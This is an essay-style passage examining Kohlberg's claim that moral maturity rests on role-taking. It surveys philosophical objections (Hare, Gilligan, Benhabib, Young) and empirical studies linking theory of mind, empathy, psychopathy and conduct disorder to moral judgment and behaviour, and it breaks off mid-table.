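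Suppose a woman always puts other people's interests before her own and would want anyone in her position to do the same. She considers everyone, she is consistent, and she could accept her principle from anyone's position. Kohlberg would presumably say that she does more than morality demands, but reversibility alone does not show this. One could object that people like her cannot settle conflicts among themselves, because two of them would each insist that the other take the last place in a lifeboat. This objection is fair if the purpose of morality is to settle conflicts, an assumption that Crysdale questions.

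Boyd replies that critics have read "justice" too narrowly. In the later work he quotes, respect for persons is the core of Stage 6, and it requires both justice and benevolence. Benevolence means wanting to promote other people's good and prevent harm to them. Justice means settling their conflicting claims while treating them as equals. Each limits the other, so Heinz's love for his wife would not entitle him to take the drug from another patient who needs it just as much.

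This makes Kohlberg's highest stage more attractive but the test less definite. Exchanging positions was supposed to show which claims should win. Now the person judging also has to balance two attitudes that Kohlberg and his colleagues described as in tension.

Kohlberg's second defence was that people actually develop in this direction. He knew philosophers would see this as the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of treating a fact about the world as if it settled what people should do. In the subtitle of his 1971 article "From Is to Ought", he joked that he would commit the fallacy and get away with it. Crysdale explains that Kohlberg denied deducing moral conclusions from facts. But Kohlberg also claimed that the order in which people develop gives an objective measure of which moral outlook is more advanced.

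A way of moral reasoning is not better just because people develop it later. People also become better at lying as they grow up, and this is not evidence in favour of lying. Claiming that a later stage is better because it handles conflicts more fairly relies on a moral standard that did not come from Kohlberg's interviews. Kohlberg admitted that he had begun his research expecting people to develop towards morality as Western philosophers had conceived it.

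Kohlberg later took a more modest position. In *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, he and Power write that philosophical analysis has to come first, and that the findings can then confirm, revise or enrich its assumptions. Crysdale reports that Kohlberg came to see evidence as complementing philosophical claims without proving them.

This answers the charge that Kohlberg deduced "ought" from "is", but it also removes much of the support his stages seemed to give the ideal of reversible judgment. If most people moved towards it as they matured, that would show that the ideal is within human reach, but not that people ought to adopt it. The rarity of Stage 6 does not refute the ideal either, just as the rarity of perfect honesty does not refute honesty as an ideal.

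### Sincere fanatics and missing chairs

A druggist who believes that property is sacred could picture himself as the dying woman in full detail and still sincerely say that he would rather die than have someone steal for him. He would then keep his claim to the drug after reversing roles, although Kohlberg assumed that he would have to withdraw it.

Hare had discussed a more frightening case, in which someone shows a Nazi evidence that his own parents were Jewish. Hare thought most Nazis would then be unable to accept their own principle, but a true fanatic would say that he and his family must die too. In 1963, Hare conceded that his argument could not persuade such a person, though he took comfort in believing that few existed.

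Hare tried again in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He now argued that the fanatic cannot fully know what it is like to be his victims unless he comes to care about what would happen to him in their place as much as they care about it themselves. The fanatic would then have to weigh their desire to live against his own desire for a world without them, and theirs would be far stronger. This is a better answer, but it depends on adding up different people's preferences, which Rawls refused to do. It also implies that the fanatics would be right if their desires were strong enough. Hare accepted this but argued that such a case would not occur in practice.

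Crysdale quotes a similar point from the philosopher William Alston, who wrote that a judgment based on "racial destiny" can be just as prescriptive as one based on Kohlberg's principle of justice. Kohlberg could reply that a racist has not really taken his victims' position, because he has false beliefs about what they are like. This reply works against the many racists who do have such beliefs, but it doesn't work against the druggist who worships property, because he could be right about every fact concerning Heinz's wife.

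Role reversal can therefore expose hypocrites and people who have never thought about the other side, but not someone who has thought about it and sincerely holds a terrible principle. So even if every good moral judgment is reversible, a reversible judgment can still be bad.

The verdict of role reversal, which Kohlberg called "moral musical chairs", also depends on whose positions are included, and the story may not mention all the people affected. For the Heinz dilemma, Kohlberg used three positions, those of Heinz, his wife and the druggist. If a second patient needs the same dose, the wife's claim to it is harder to defend, because she would have to uphold it from the position of someone who will die if she gets it. Perhaps both patients could accept drawing lots. One could also include future patients, who may suffer if chemists stop looking for new drugs because people steal them.

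Crysdale makes a related criticism of the claim that moral judgments become more universal at each stage. A person at any stage thinks his judgments apply to everyone in his social world, but he counts more people as "everyone" at later stages. A citizen of a slave-owning town might sincerely imagine trading places with every other citizen and never think of doing so with a slave, yet his judgments could be perfectly reversible among the people he counts.

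One can ask a citizen who excludes slaves from moral consideration whether he would still accept the exclusion if he were a slave. It is hard to answer honestly while keeping slaves. But the question works because a slave has a point of view that the citizen can imagine. It helps less with a human embryo or a river, because people disagree about whether either has a point of view. Mead's appeal to everyone who can rationally appreciate the situation would leave out babies, who plainly matter. A wider rule might include every creature that can suffer. Any such rule needs its own argument, because role reversal only works on the parties one has already agreed to include.

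### Care for particular people

A stranger could make the same claim to the drug as Heinz's wife, and it would still hold when the roles were exchanged. Kohlberg thought this was a strength of his procedure. The psychologist Carol Gilligan, who worked with him at Harvard, thought his theory neglected how people live in relationships with particular others.

Gilligan reached this view by studying people who had real decisions to make. Larrabee, in *Gender and Moral Development*, recounts that Gilligan had planned to study Harvard students facing the Vietnam draft. After the draft ended and the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973, she turned instead to women deciding whether to end a pregnancy. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she reported that these women often asked how to avoid hurting the people who depended on them, and seldom treated the problem as one of competing rights. Some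 at first thought that being good meant sacrificing themselves. The more mature came to think they had to care for their own needs as well as other people's.

Gilligan also compared how two eleven-year-olds answered the Heinz dilemma. Jake said Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money, and he compared the dilemma to a maths problem. Amy said Heinz should not steal it, but that his wife should not die either. She pointed out that he might go to prison, and then nobody could help his wife if she fell ill again. She thought Heinz should borrow the money or talk to the druggist until they found another way. Amy scored lower than Jake on Kohlberg's scale.

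Amy was arguably doing what ideal role-taking requires. She considered what would happen to Heinz and his wife after the theft, and she looked for an arrangement that the druggist could accept too. If the druggist agreed to wait for his money, everyone could accept the result whichever person's position they took, whereas defending the theft requires an argument that the druggist *ought* to accept it. A defender of Kohlberg can rightly object that Amy avoided the question, since Heinz had already asked for more time and been refused, but people in real disputes rarely know that further talk is useless. Her low score is better evidence against the dilemma and its scoring than against reversibility. This argument does not depend on whether girls answer like Amy more often than boys do.

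The philosopher Seyla Benhabib tried to keep both Kohlberg's concern with fairness and Gilligan's with relationships. She distinguished seeing someone as a generalized other, a rational being with the same rights and duties as everybody else, from seeing her as a concrete other, a person with her own history, needs and feelings. In *The Justification-Application Spectrum*, Wu (2021) illustrates the difference with a dispute at a badminton club. Several young players described what they said a coach had done to them, asking people to listen to their particular experiences. Others asked people to withhold judgment until he had replied, appealing to a protection that anyone facing an accusation should have.

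Benhabib argued that Rawls's veil of ignorance removes the concrete other. People who know nothing about their own lives have no differences to understand, so they have nobody distinct to trade places with. She proposed real conversation instead. In Wu's summary, participants ask what others would want in the affected person's position, and they may bring in personal history as well as general principles. They can discuss any subject and change the rules of the conversation.

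Her criticism applies to Rawls more than to Kohlberg's first step, in which the person judging knows exactly whose position she is taking. But it does show that this step requires detailed knowledge of that person. To take Daniel's position, Ines needs to know who he is, that he had promised his father to be on time, and that she has borrowed his things before. If she imagines only "a person whose bicycle is missing", his claim will seem much weaker to her.

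### Whether anyone can trade places

Ines might try hard and still misunderstand Daniel. She does not care much about her possessions and would happily lend a bicycle to anyone. When she imagines finding the hall empty, she feels a moment's annoyance and then thinks of the bus. Because she has imagined how she would feel in his hall, rather than how Daniel would, she concludes that he is overreacting.

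The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued against Benhabib in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997) that people differ too much in their histories and social positions to understand one another by imagining themselves in each other's place. When they try, she thought, they tend to project their own fears and wishes onto the other person. One of her examples was a survey for a plan to ration health care in Oregon, in which people without disabilities had to imagine living with one. Many said they would rather be dead, though most disabled people do not see their own lives that way. The survey was meant to include disabled people's perspective, but it could have harmed them.

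Smith had seen part of the difficulty when he wrote that, to sympathise with you, I should imagine having your character as well as your circumstances. But Ines cannot learn Daniel's character by imagining harder. Young's remedy was to ask and listen while staying open to surprise, an openness she called wonder. She called the resulting relationship asymmetrical reciprocity, because people owe one another respect and attention even though their positions are not interchangeable.

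Wu defends Benhabib by treating the imagined exchange as a way to become open to what the other person will say. Ines may start by guessing how Daniel feels, as long as she lets him correct her. Wu also doubts that people can tell who is at a disadvantage before talking, since someone may be privileged in one respect but not in another. People also don't need to tell their whole life stories, because they can choose the parts that bear on the dispute.

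Listening can go wrong as well. Wu gives the example of police departments that respond to complaints about police violence by asking for more money for training, when many of the people protesting wanted the money spent on their communities. Wu uses the example against Young, but it is as much a problem for Benhabib, because a powerful participant in any conversation can misdescribe what others have asked for. A listener can also make the opposite mistake and accept too much of what others say. If Daniel says that Ines always takes what she wants, she should try to understand why he thinks so, but she need not agree. La Caze (2020), in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, similarly argues that self-respect complicates Young's account. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency* argues that people need both symmetry and asymmetry to recognise one another.

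Young's objection weakens role reversal more as a method than as a standard. A verdict that both housemates could accept in either position may still be the right one, even if neither can discover it alone. But a psychologist testing moral development usually interviews one person about fictional characters. The interviewee may describe the druggist's point of view in detail and with sympathy but still get it wrong, and there is no real druggist to correct the mistake.

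### Coordinating viewpoints without stages

Some developmental psychologists have kept Kohlberg's role-reversal test, which he called musical chairs, but given up his stages. In *Conceptualizations of Knowledge in Structuring Approaches to Moral Development*, Carpendale, Parnell and Wallbridge (2021) reject two common explanations of where moral norms come from, that people are born with them and that the surrounding culture imposes them. They argue that both explain what causes a person to behave in a certain way, but not why she feels obliged to or how she could come to think that her culture is wrong.

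Carpendale and colleagues call their own answer process-relational. It draws on Piaget's view that children learn fairness by settling disputes with one another. They stress that the children like each other and want to go on playing. By explaining their wishes and listening, the children already treat each other as people whose views count, long before they can state a principle of fairness. Later they learn to put into words what they have been doing. On this account, morality is a way of reaching decisions by coordinating everyone's viewpoint. Carpendale and colleagues regret that Kohlberg combined this idea with what they consider a mistaken view of Piaget's stages.

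This deals with several of the objections. Affection is there from the beginning, so nobody has to add care to a theory of justice later. The children can ask about each other's wishes instead of guessing, and they soon find out if they are wrong. Carpendale and colleagues also think the circle of viewpoints can widen from friends to the rest of society, and even to other species and the natural world, but they do not explain how people would coordinate viewpoints with another species.

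They are less successful in getting from how morality develops to what people ought to do. They suggest that ideas of justice emerge reliably under the right conditions, just as a mature forest in the Pacific Northwest regularly consists of red cedar and Douglas fir without anyone having planned it. They acknowledge that bullying also emerges reliably among children, but reply that one has to explain how morality is possible before one can explain how it fails. That is a sensible order for research, but it doesn't explain why the cooperative game is better than the bully's. For that they turn to Mead's view that moral norms need reasons that nobody involved could rationally reject, which is very close to Kohlberg's reversibility.

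Carpendale and colleagues offer a theory but no new experiment, so their account needs evidence from children who are settling disputes. It would also call for a different test from Kohlberg's, in which an interviewer asks one person to give reasons about Heinz. A researcher would instead watch two people in a real conflict to see whether each asks what the other wants, gives reasons the other can use, and changes a proposal after hearing an objection.

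## Studies of children: does perspective-taking come before moral judgment?

Kohlberg claimed that children cannot reach a moral stage until they have reached the matching stage of role-taking. Psychologists can test this by measuring moral judgment and role-taking in the same children.

In 1968 the psychologist John Flavell published a test of role-taking that uses a picture story. A child looks at seven pictures and tells the story they show, in which a boy runs away from a fierce dog, climbs an apple tree and eats an apple. The experimenter then takes away the three pictures that show why the boy ran. A second adult comes in, and the child has to predict what story that adult would tell from the remaining four. A child who answers that the boy is escaping from the dog has not set aside what she knows and the second adult doesn't. Flavell found that older pupils did better than younger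 ones.

In 1971 Selman reported that children who were better at role-taking tended to reason at higher moral stages. Kohlberg would expect this, but it supports his theory less than it may seem to.

### What a precondition looks like in the data

Suppose a psychologist tests 100 children, and the results come out like this:

| | Reasons at moral Stage 3 | Reasons at a lower stage |
|---|---|---|
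| Can take a bystander's view | 20 | 40 |
| Cannot take a bystander's view | 0 | 40 |

Kohlberg's claim depends on the zero. The 40 children who can take a bystander's view but reason at a lower stage are no problem for him, because he never said that role-taking was enough. For a table like this, one can calculate the correlation by multiplying the numbers along each diagonal, subtracting one product from the other, and dividing by the square root of the four row and column totals multiplied together:

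(20 × 40 − 40 × 0) ÷ √(60 × 40 × 20 × 80) = 0.41

Now imagine another 100 children. Thirty have both abilities, 40 have neither, 20 have only role-taking, and 10 reason at Stage 3 without being able to take a bystander's view. Kohlberg thought that last combination was impossible, yet the correlation is again 0.41. Reporting only the correlation therefore doesn't test his claim.

Test errors can also produce false counterexamples. If a role-taking test fails one in ten of the children who have the ability, about two of the 20 children at Stage 3 will seem to lack it. The role-taking and moral judgment tests may differ in difficulty too. Children can usually pick a correct answer before they can explain one, so they might pass a multiple-choice test of role-taking years before they do well in an interview about Heinz, even if neither ability depends on the other.

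For *Moral Reasoning: its Relation to Logical Thinking and Role-Taking* (1978), Marion Smith tested 100 children aged 8 to 14 and found that logical thinking, role-taking and moral reasoning all correlated positively. She also found some evidence that, at comparable levels of complexity, children mastered logical thinking first, then role-taking, then moral reasoning.

However, only five of the 100 children had reached Stage 3, and they still used some Stage 2 reasoning. Five children are too few to show that role-taking is necessary for Stage 3. If 60% of all the children could take a bystander's view, and this ability had nothing to do with moral reasoning, there would still be about an 8% chance that all five had it (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Smith's results are better evidence that logical thinking is not enough to reach Stage 3, since many of the children who scored well on it had not reached that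 stage.

*Moral Development and its Relation to Perspective Taking Ability* compares children aged 5 to 6, 8 to 9 and 11 to 12. Perspective-taking and moral reasoning both improved with age, but perspective-taking had a significant effect on moral reasoning only in the youngest group. This could be because perspective-taking is a precondition for moral reasoning, and so stops explaining differences between children once they all have it. The same pattern would appear if the perspective-taking tasks were too easy for the older children. Kohlberg thought that each new moral stage needed a more advanced kind of role-taking, so he would expect a harder test to show an effect at 11 or 12.

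### Whether children can learn from arguments above their stage

In the 1960s, Kohlberg's colleague Elliot Turiel began testing whether children advance after hearing moral arguments from the stage above their own. Walker used this method in 1980 to test whether children must reach both the beginnings of formal operations and the third stage of role-taking before they can advance to moral Stage 3. He presented Stage 3 arguments to children who reasoned at Stage 2, some of whom met both preconditions while others lacked one or both. If Kohlberg was right, the children who lacked a precondition should not have advanced.

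Walker reported that only children with both preconditions moved up to Stage 3. This is better evidence than a correlation measured at one time, because the children had the role-taking ability before their moral reasoning changed. It also explains why a good argument may fail with a particular child. If she cannot yet imagine how Heinz and the druggist look to someone who knows them both, she can make little use of an argument about what a decent person would think of them.

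But Walker could not randomly assign children to have the role-taking ability. Those who had it may also have been more attentive, or more practised in arguing with their friends. A stronger experiment would teach role-taking to half of a group, chosen at random, and then give everyone the same moral arguments. If the trained children advanced further, the training very probably caused the difference, though researchers would still have to check that the lessons themselves had not taught Stage 3 reasoning.

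### Following people for twenty years and across countries

Kohlberg also needed to show that individuals go through his stages in order. Comparing ten-year-olds with sixteen-year-olds cannot show this, since the older children might have skipped stages or reached them in a different order. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues therefore followed Kohlberg's Chicago boys into adulthood, and in 1983 they published the results of twenty years of interviews. The participants generally moved up through the stages in the predicted order and seldom went back.

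This supports a sequence in moral reasoning, at least among American men. It provides little evidence about role-taking, because a boy who moved from Stage 2 to Stage 3 between two interviews could have improved at role-taking before, during or after the change. *Taking Off the Training Wheels*, by Pawluk, Drumm and Pawluk, reports that Kohlberg also cited longitudinal research in Turkey and Israel as showing the same order of stages in women as well as men.

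In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. According to *The Moral Development of the Child*, he concluded that one could regard Stages 1 to 4 as universal, or at least the stages up to the transition between Stages 3 and 4.

Snarey's conclusion does not extend to post-conventional reasoning, at Stages 5 and 6. Most people may never learn to reason this way, or they may do so in terms that the scoring manual does not cover. Someone who settles a dispute by asking how two families can go on living next to each other may have considered everyone's position carefully without mentioning the rights that a scorer trained on American interviews looks for. A low score would then be a poor measure of how well that person takes other people's perspectives.

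### Moral rules and conventions

If someone asks a four-year-old whether it is all right to hit another child, she will probably say no. Kohlberg would expect her to think that hitting is wrong because adults punish it. Turiel tested this by asking children whether hitting would be all right at a school where the teacher allowed it. Children usually say it would still be wrong, but they are much more likely to say that coming to school in pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

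Turiel distinguished moral rules, which concern things like harm and fairness, from conventional rules, which help a particular group run smoothly. People also recognise a personal domain, such as the choice of friends, in which they think nobody should make rules for them. Lumen Learning's *Moral Development* says that about forty years of research have supported these distinctions in children, adolescents and adults.

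Kohlberg's description of young children has a serious problem. It implies that a child at Stage 1 will think whatever the authorities permit is right, yet children well below the age for Stage 3 say that a teacher cannot make hitting right. His interviews may have missed this because they require a child to explain a complicated conflict between life, property and the law. A child who cannot put her reasons into words may fall back on the fact that thieves go to prison.

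A defender of Kohlberg could reply that hitting is an easy case. Nobody in Turiel's question has a good competing claim, as the druggist does in Kohlberg's dilemma, so the child does not have to weigh one person's position against another's. This is fair, but it means that children make some genuine moral judgments before they can weigh positions in this way.

Even these early judgments may depend on a simpler kind of perspective-taking. Rottman and Young (2015), in a chapter of *The Moral Brain*, write that typically developing children spontaneously take the perspective of victims and so appreciate their pain. A child may think hitting is wrong because she understands that it hurts the other child. Understanding this is much easier than working out how Holly and her father each see a promise.

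Rottman and Young also describe evidence that rowdy, extroverted children may grasp certain moral concepts early, perhaps because they get into more fights and see more of the consequences. Aggressive children, however, have no consistent advantage. This explanation would fit Piaget's view that children learn about morality from their disputes. It also suggests that a child may learn that hitting is wrong by watching someone cry, without being especially good at imagining other people's feelings.

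Theory of mind does not have a simple relation to the distinction between moral and conventional rules either. Hao and Liu (2016), in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, describe a study in which Judith Smetana and colleagues examined whether preschoolers thought moral transgressions were wrong regardless of the rules. Better theory of mind influenced these judgments positively during some periods of development and negatively during others.

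Something resembling Kohlberg's highest stage may also appear early. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* tested children aged 4 to 11 on stories about actions that are harmless if one person does them but cause trouble if everyone does. The study looked at the pattern of the children's verdicts, which resembled that of adults, whereas Kohlberg had scored the reasons people gave. This does not show that the children had imagined anyone else's position, because a person can object to everyone taking fish from a lake simply by working out that no fish would be left.

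### Accidents and false beliefs

Perspective-taking is most clearly connected to moral judgment when someone causes harm by accident. Ines did not know that Daniel had missed her note, and someone who overlooks this will blame her for ignoring him. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* reports that most children judge intentional harm more severely than accidental harm, so the question is whether they can tell the two apart.

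Melanie Killen and colleagues tested this in 2011 with a story about a child who helps tidy a classroom and throws away a paper bag, not knowing that a classmate's cupcake is inside. To judge this child fairly, one has to understand that the child thought the bag was rubbish. Children who failed a false-belief question about the story were more likely to think the character had meant to do something bad.

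This result supports the view that good moral judgment requires perspective-taking, but only in a limited sense. A child who misunderstands the story may already think that people deserve more blame for harm they intend, but be applying that principle to a false picture of what happened. If an adult told her that the helper thought the bag was empty, she might judge fairly without having worked out the helper's belief herself.

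Moral judgment can also affect how children understand other people's minds. Preschoolers are more likely to say that someone caused a side effect on purpose if the side effect was bad. A child who is already angry about the cupcake may therefore decide that the helper meant it. If each ability can affect the other, a correlation between false-belief scores and moral judgments cannot show which came first.

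Lane and colleagues (2010) treat understanding beliefs and emotions as early forms of role-taking. By age five, children typically know that a person's feelings may differ from what her face shows, but children of the same age vary greatly in such skills. Hao and Liu report that Lane and colleagues found that preschoolers who better understood false beliefs were more likely to mention people's psychological needs in their moral reasoning. So theory of mind is related to what children consider relevant, as well as to whether they get the facts right.

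In *The relationship between theory of mind and moral sensitivity*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked whether empathy explains such a connection. They tested 130 children aged 4 and 5 from a kindergarten in Qingyang, China. In one false-belief task, each child found a pen in a toothpaste box and guessed what another child would expect to find there. In the empathy test, the children heard stories, such as one in which Peppa Pig loses her dog, and earned one point for saying how Peppa felt and another for feeling the same way. The researchers measured moral sensitivity by asking about 28 situations, including one in which a child punches a classmate.

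Du and colleagues found that children with better theory of mind scored higher on moral sensitivity, even after the researchers controlled for verbal IQ and gender. Empathy statistically accounted for part of this relation among the four-year-olds and all of it among the five-year-olds. The researchers suggest that understanding what others think helps children empathise with them, which in turn makes the children more sensitive to moral problems.

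The explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured each child at only one age, so they could not observe one ability leading to another. Half of the empathy score also came from identifying Peppa's feelings, which is a form of affective perspective-taking. The analysis may therefore partly reflect an overlap between two tests of understanding minds. Turiel separated moral rules from conventional ones, but this questionnaire counted ignoring a teacher's guidance and using someone else's toothbrush as moral transgressions, along with the punch.

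### Whether children who understand others treat them better

A child can use her understanding of other people to comfort them or to tease them more effectively. Psychologists call actions that benefit others, such as helping, sharing and comforting, prosocial behaviour. In 2016 Kana Imuta and colleagues combined many studies in a meta-analysis and found that children with better theory of mind tended to behave more prosocially, but the relation was weak.

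Experiments on sharing help show why. In the ultimatum game, one child proposes how to divide something, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, one child decides the split and the other can't refuse it. Du and colleagues cite a study in which children who did well on false-belief tasks were more likely to be generous in the dictator game if their partner had just made them a fair offer in the ultimatum game. They may have seen the offer as goodwill and wanted to return it. But Hao and Liu cite another study in which children who passed false-belief tasks shared less than those who failed. Knowing what a partner expects can help a child share fairly or work out how little she can give.

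Hao and Liu tested 204 people in Beijing, using the same tasks for all ages, to see whether these relations change with age. To measure theory of mind, they read participants five stories and asked why a character had said something. In one story, a captured soldier knows that his enemies expect him to lie about where his army's tanks are. He tells them truthfully that the tanks are in the mountains, so that they will look by the sea instead. A full explanation of what the soldier was thinking earned two points and a partial one earned one, so the highest possible total was 10.

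The participants also judged four versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway train by causing someone else's death. Hao and Liu recorded whether the participants considered this impermissible and how strongly. Finally, the experimenter said that another participant was temporarily unavailable and asked for help with that person's survey. Participants could refuse or choose how many of its ten questions to answer.

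Younger adults had the best theory of mind. In three of the four dilemmas, they were also the most likely to reject killing one person. However, children aged 8 to 10 helped more than either group of adults, as measured by how many extra questions they answered.

Hao and Liu concluded that better theory of mind went with less opposition to sacrificing one person among children, adolescents and older adults, but with more opposition among younger adults. They also concluded that it went with more helping among children and less among adolescents. The number of significant correlations behind these conclusions was small:

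| Age group | Participants | Theory of mind and opposition to the sacrifice (out of 48 correlations) | Theory of mind and helping (out of 12 correlations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 8–10 | 48 | 3 negative | 2 positive |
| Adolescents, 13–15 | 45 | 3 negative | 3 negative |
| Younger adults, 18–24 | 62 | 1 positive | none |
| Older adults, 60–70 | 49 | 1 negative | none |

Of the 240 correlations, 13 were significant at the 5% level. If theory of mind were unrelated to all the other measures, about 12 would still be expected to reach significance by chance (240 × 0.05). Hao and Liu acknowledge that testing so many correlations could produce false positives, but they did not correct for this because they were making a first attempt to find the trends. The supposed reversal among younger adults depends on a single correlation of 0.31 between understanding the soldier's double bluff and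 one of the trolley verdicts.

The result for adolescents is harder to dismiss. Those who better understood a story about a white lie helped with fewer questions (a correlation of −0.55). Hao and Liu suggest that adolescents use their understanding of others less kindly than children do because antisocial behaviour can make them popular. But the experimenter had told everyone that helping was completely voluntary, and an adolescent who understands polite untruths may have felt more comfortable saying no. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a request that is harder to refuse with a clear conscience, such as helping someone who is hurt.

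The trolley problem is also a doubtful measure of moral maturity. Hao and Liu link the refusal to sacrifice one person to Kohlberg's post-conventional respect for equal rights, but they scored verdicts, while Kohlberg scored the reasons behind them. Someone who imagines being each of the six people on the tracks might well decide to save the five. A person equally likely to be any of the six would have a five in six chance of living if the train changed tracks and a one in six chance if it did not.

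The older adults' lower scores on theory of mind may reflect less schooling as well as age. The younger adults were all undergraduates, while 22 of the 49 older adults had not gone beyond junior high school.

### Whether moral reasoning predicts conduct

Even if perspective-taking helps children reach a higher moral stage, they may not behave any better. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. They found that a child who cheated in one situation might well be honest in another. This makes it hard to predict from any test of moral reasoning what a child will do on a particular occasion, although such a test may better predict her behavior across many occasions.

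Kohlberg thought conduct should become more consistent at higher stages. Crain explains that the feelings and opinions of others, which matter most at Stage 3, change from one situation to the next, while the laws that matter at Stage 4 are more stable. A boy who wants his friends' approval may be honest with one group and cheat with another. If he instead believes society depends on its rules, he has the same reason to be honest with both.

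In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed the research on moral reasoning and moral action. Most of the studies found a relation between the two, but its strength varied a good deal with the kind of conduct. For example, the evidence was relatively good for delinquency, but weaker for the idea that people at the post-conventional stages are better at resisting pressure to conform. This is a reason for caution about the finding, from a small group of students in Milgram's obedience experiment, that Kohlberg's Type B participants were much more likely to stop giving shocks.

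The relation is imperfect partly because people at the same moral stage can reach different verdicts. Two people at Stage 4 may disagree about Heinz because one thinks first of the law against theft and the other of a husband's duty to his wife. They could behave in opposite ways and both be acting on their beliefs. To test whether people live up to their moral reasoning, a researcher has to know more than their stage; the researcher has to ask what they think they should do in the situation and then see whether they do it.

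People also fail to do what they think is right. Blasi came to think that moral identity, meaning how important being a good person is to someone's sense of who she is, links moral judgment to action. If Ines thinks of herself as considerate and decides that she owes Daniel an apology, refusing to apologise will feel like a betrayal of herself. If being considerate matters little to her, she may reach the same judgment and do nothing. Moral identity plausibly explains why two people with equally good moral reasoning behave differently, but it is difficult to measure. Researchers often ask people how important it is to them to be honest or kind, and a dishonest person has a reason to say that it matters a great deal.

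## People who understand others well and treat them badly, and the reverse

Children who understand other minds better tend to behave a little more kindly, but the relation is weak, so many people must understand others well and treat them badly, or the reverse. Psychologists call this a dissociation, meaning that someone has one ability but lacks another that usually comes with it.

Suppose Ruth understood both housemates perfectly and used what she knew to keep them quarrelling. If moral maturity includes conduct, people like her are evidence that perspective-taking is not sufficient for it. People who judge well without perspective-taking are evidence that it is neither necessary for moral maturity nor part of it. Perspective-taking could still be a usable measure despite a few exceptions of either kind.

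Researchers have looked for people like Ruth among bullies and people with psychopathic traits, and for the opposite pattern among autistic people. Most of the studies compare group averages, which cannot show what any one member can do, let alone whether that person is good.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes low empathy, a readiness to manipulate others and poor impulse control. In prisons, clinicians usually assess it with a checklist that covers a person's character and criminal behaviour.

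Psychopaths have a reputation for reading people well and not caring about them. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) cites three studies in which adults with psychopathy had no trouble taking other people's perspectives. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* found almost no correlation (0.087) between prisoners' psychopathy scores and their scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people choose the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. But some researchers think this test measures how well people recognise emotions in faces, which is only a small part of understanding what someone thinks.

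The larger body of evidence suggests the opposite. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on theory-of-mind tasks, both those about thoughts and those about feelings. The result held when the researchers excluded tasks that people could solve without attributing a mental state to anyone. The relation was stronger for traits such as callousness and manipulativeness than for impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour, so manipulative people are, on average, worse at inferring what others think and feel.

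In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025) asked 92 healthy adults questions about characters in a film and found that those who scored higher for meanness made fewer mistakes. But the average meanness score was 44, which is implausibly high for a group made up largely of students, given that the highest score was 57. The study needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

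The gifted manipulator is therefore not typical of people with psychopathic traits. Some of them may still understand others very well, and a few such people would be enough to show that understanding others doesn't guarantee treating them well. On average, though, perspective-taking scores fall as callousness rises, which gives some support to using perspective-taking as a measure of moral development.

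Most theory-of-mind tests require people to work out what someone else thinks, so they cannot show whether people would do it unprompted. In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested whether prisoners took another's perspective unprompted and whether they could do so when required. Participants saw a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls and had to say quickly how many dots they themselves could see. Most people slow down on this task if the figure can see a different number, as though they had worked out its view without meaning to. Offenders with high psychopathy scores slowed down less, although they could take the figure's view when the task required it. Critics of the task think people may slow down simply because the figure draws their attention to one side of the room, as an arrow would.

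If Drayton and colleagues are right, a person may do well on a test of perspective-taking but seldom use the ability when he has nothing to gain. *Thinking about Others' Minds* describes a similar gap between ability and habit in boys with conduct problems. A test of moral development would then have to measure whether someone considers other people without being prompted. Ines, for example, could probably have worked out that Daniel might not go into the kitchen if anybody had asked her.

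Even when people are prompted to imagine another person's pain, they may not feel concern. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 imprisoned men as they looked at pictures of injuries and imagined that the pain was their own or someone else's. The men with high psychopathy scores showed typical brain responses when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined another person's. Brain activity is only indirect evidence of what people feel, but a man like this might imagine himself in Heinz's wife's place and be moved only while he was thinking about himself.

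These studies concern conduct and feeling, so they don't show whether people with psychopathy also judge badly. James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic offenders did not separate moral rules from conventional ones. They tended to say that breaking either kind would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it, but prisoners might also say this to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told offenders in advance how many of the acts on a list were morally wrong, so that nobody could gain by condemning them all. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, although scores on some individual traits did. At least some psychopathic offenders therefore seem to know what is wrong and do it anyway.

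### Callous children and ringleaders

Conduct disorder is a diagnosis for children who persistently hurt others or break rules. Many of them also have attention problems, anxiety or depression, and some have been through traumatic events. Between a quarter and a half of children with conduct disorder show little guilt or concern for other people's feelings, which psychologists call callous-unemotional traits.

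Anastassiou-Hadjicharalambous and Warden (2008), in *Cognitive and affective perspective-taking in conduct-disordered children*, suspected that earlier studies had disagreed because they had mixed callous children with others. They tested children aged 7 to 10, nearly all of them boys, with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Louise wants a CD by the band Boyzone for her birthday. She accidentally sees a CD by All Saints, whom she hates, in her sister Mary's bag. Mary gives her the Boyzone CD, but before unwrapping it Louise says, "I really like All Saints now." The experimenter asked why Louise said this, to test whether the child understood Louise's thoughts, and then asked how Mary felt when she heard it.

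The children could earn up to 12 points for questions about thoughts and 12 for questions about feelings. The table gives the median scores, along with how adults who knew the children rated their conduct problems.

| | Conduct disorder, callous | Conduct disorder, less callous | No conduct disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 30 | 42 | 50 |
| Conduct problems | 18 | 15 | 4 |
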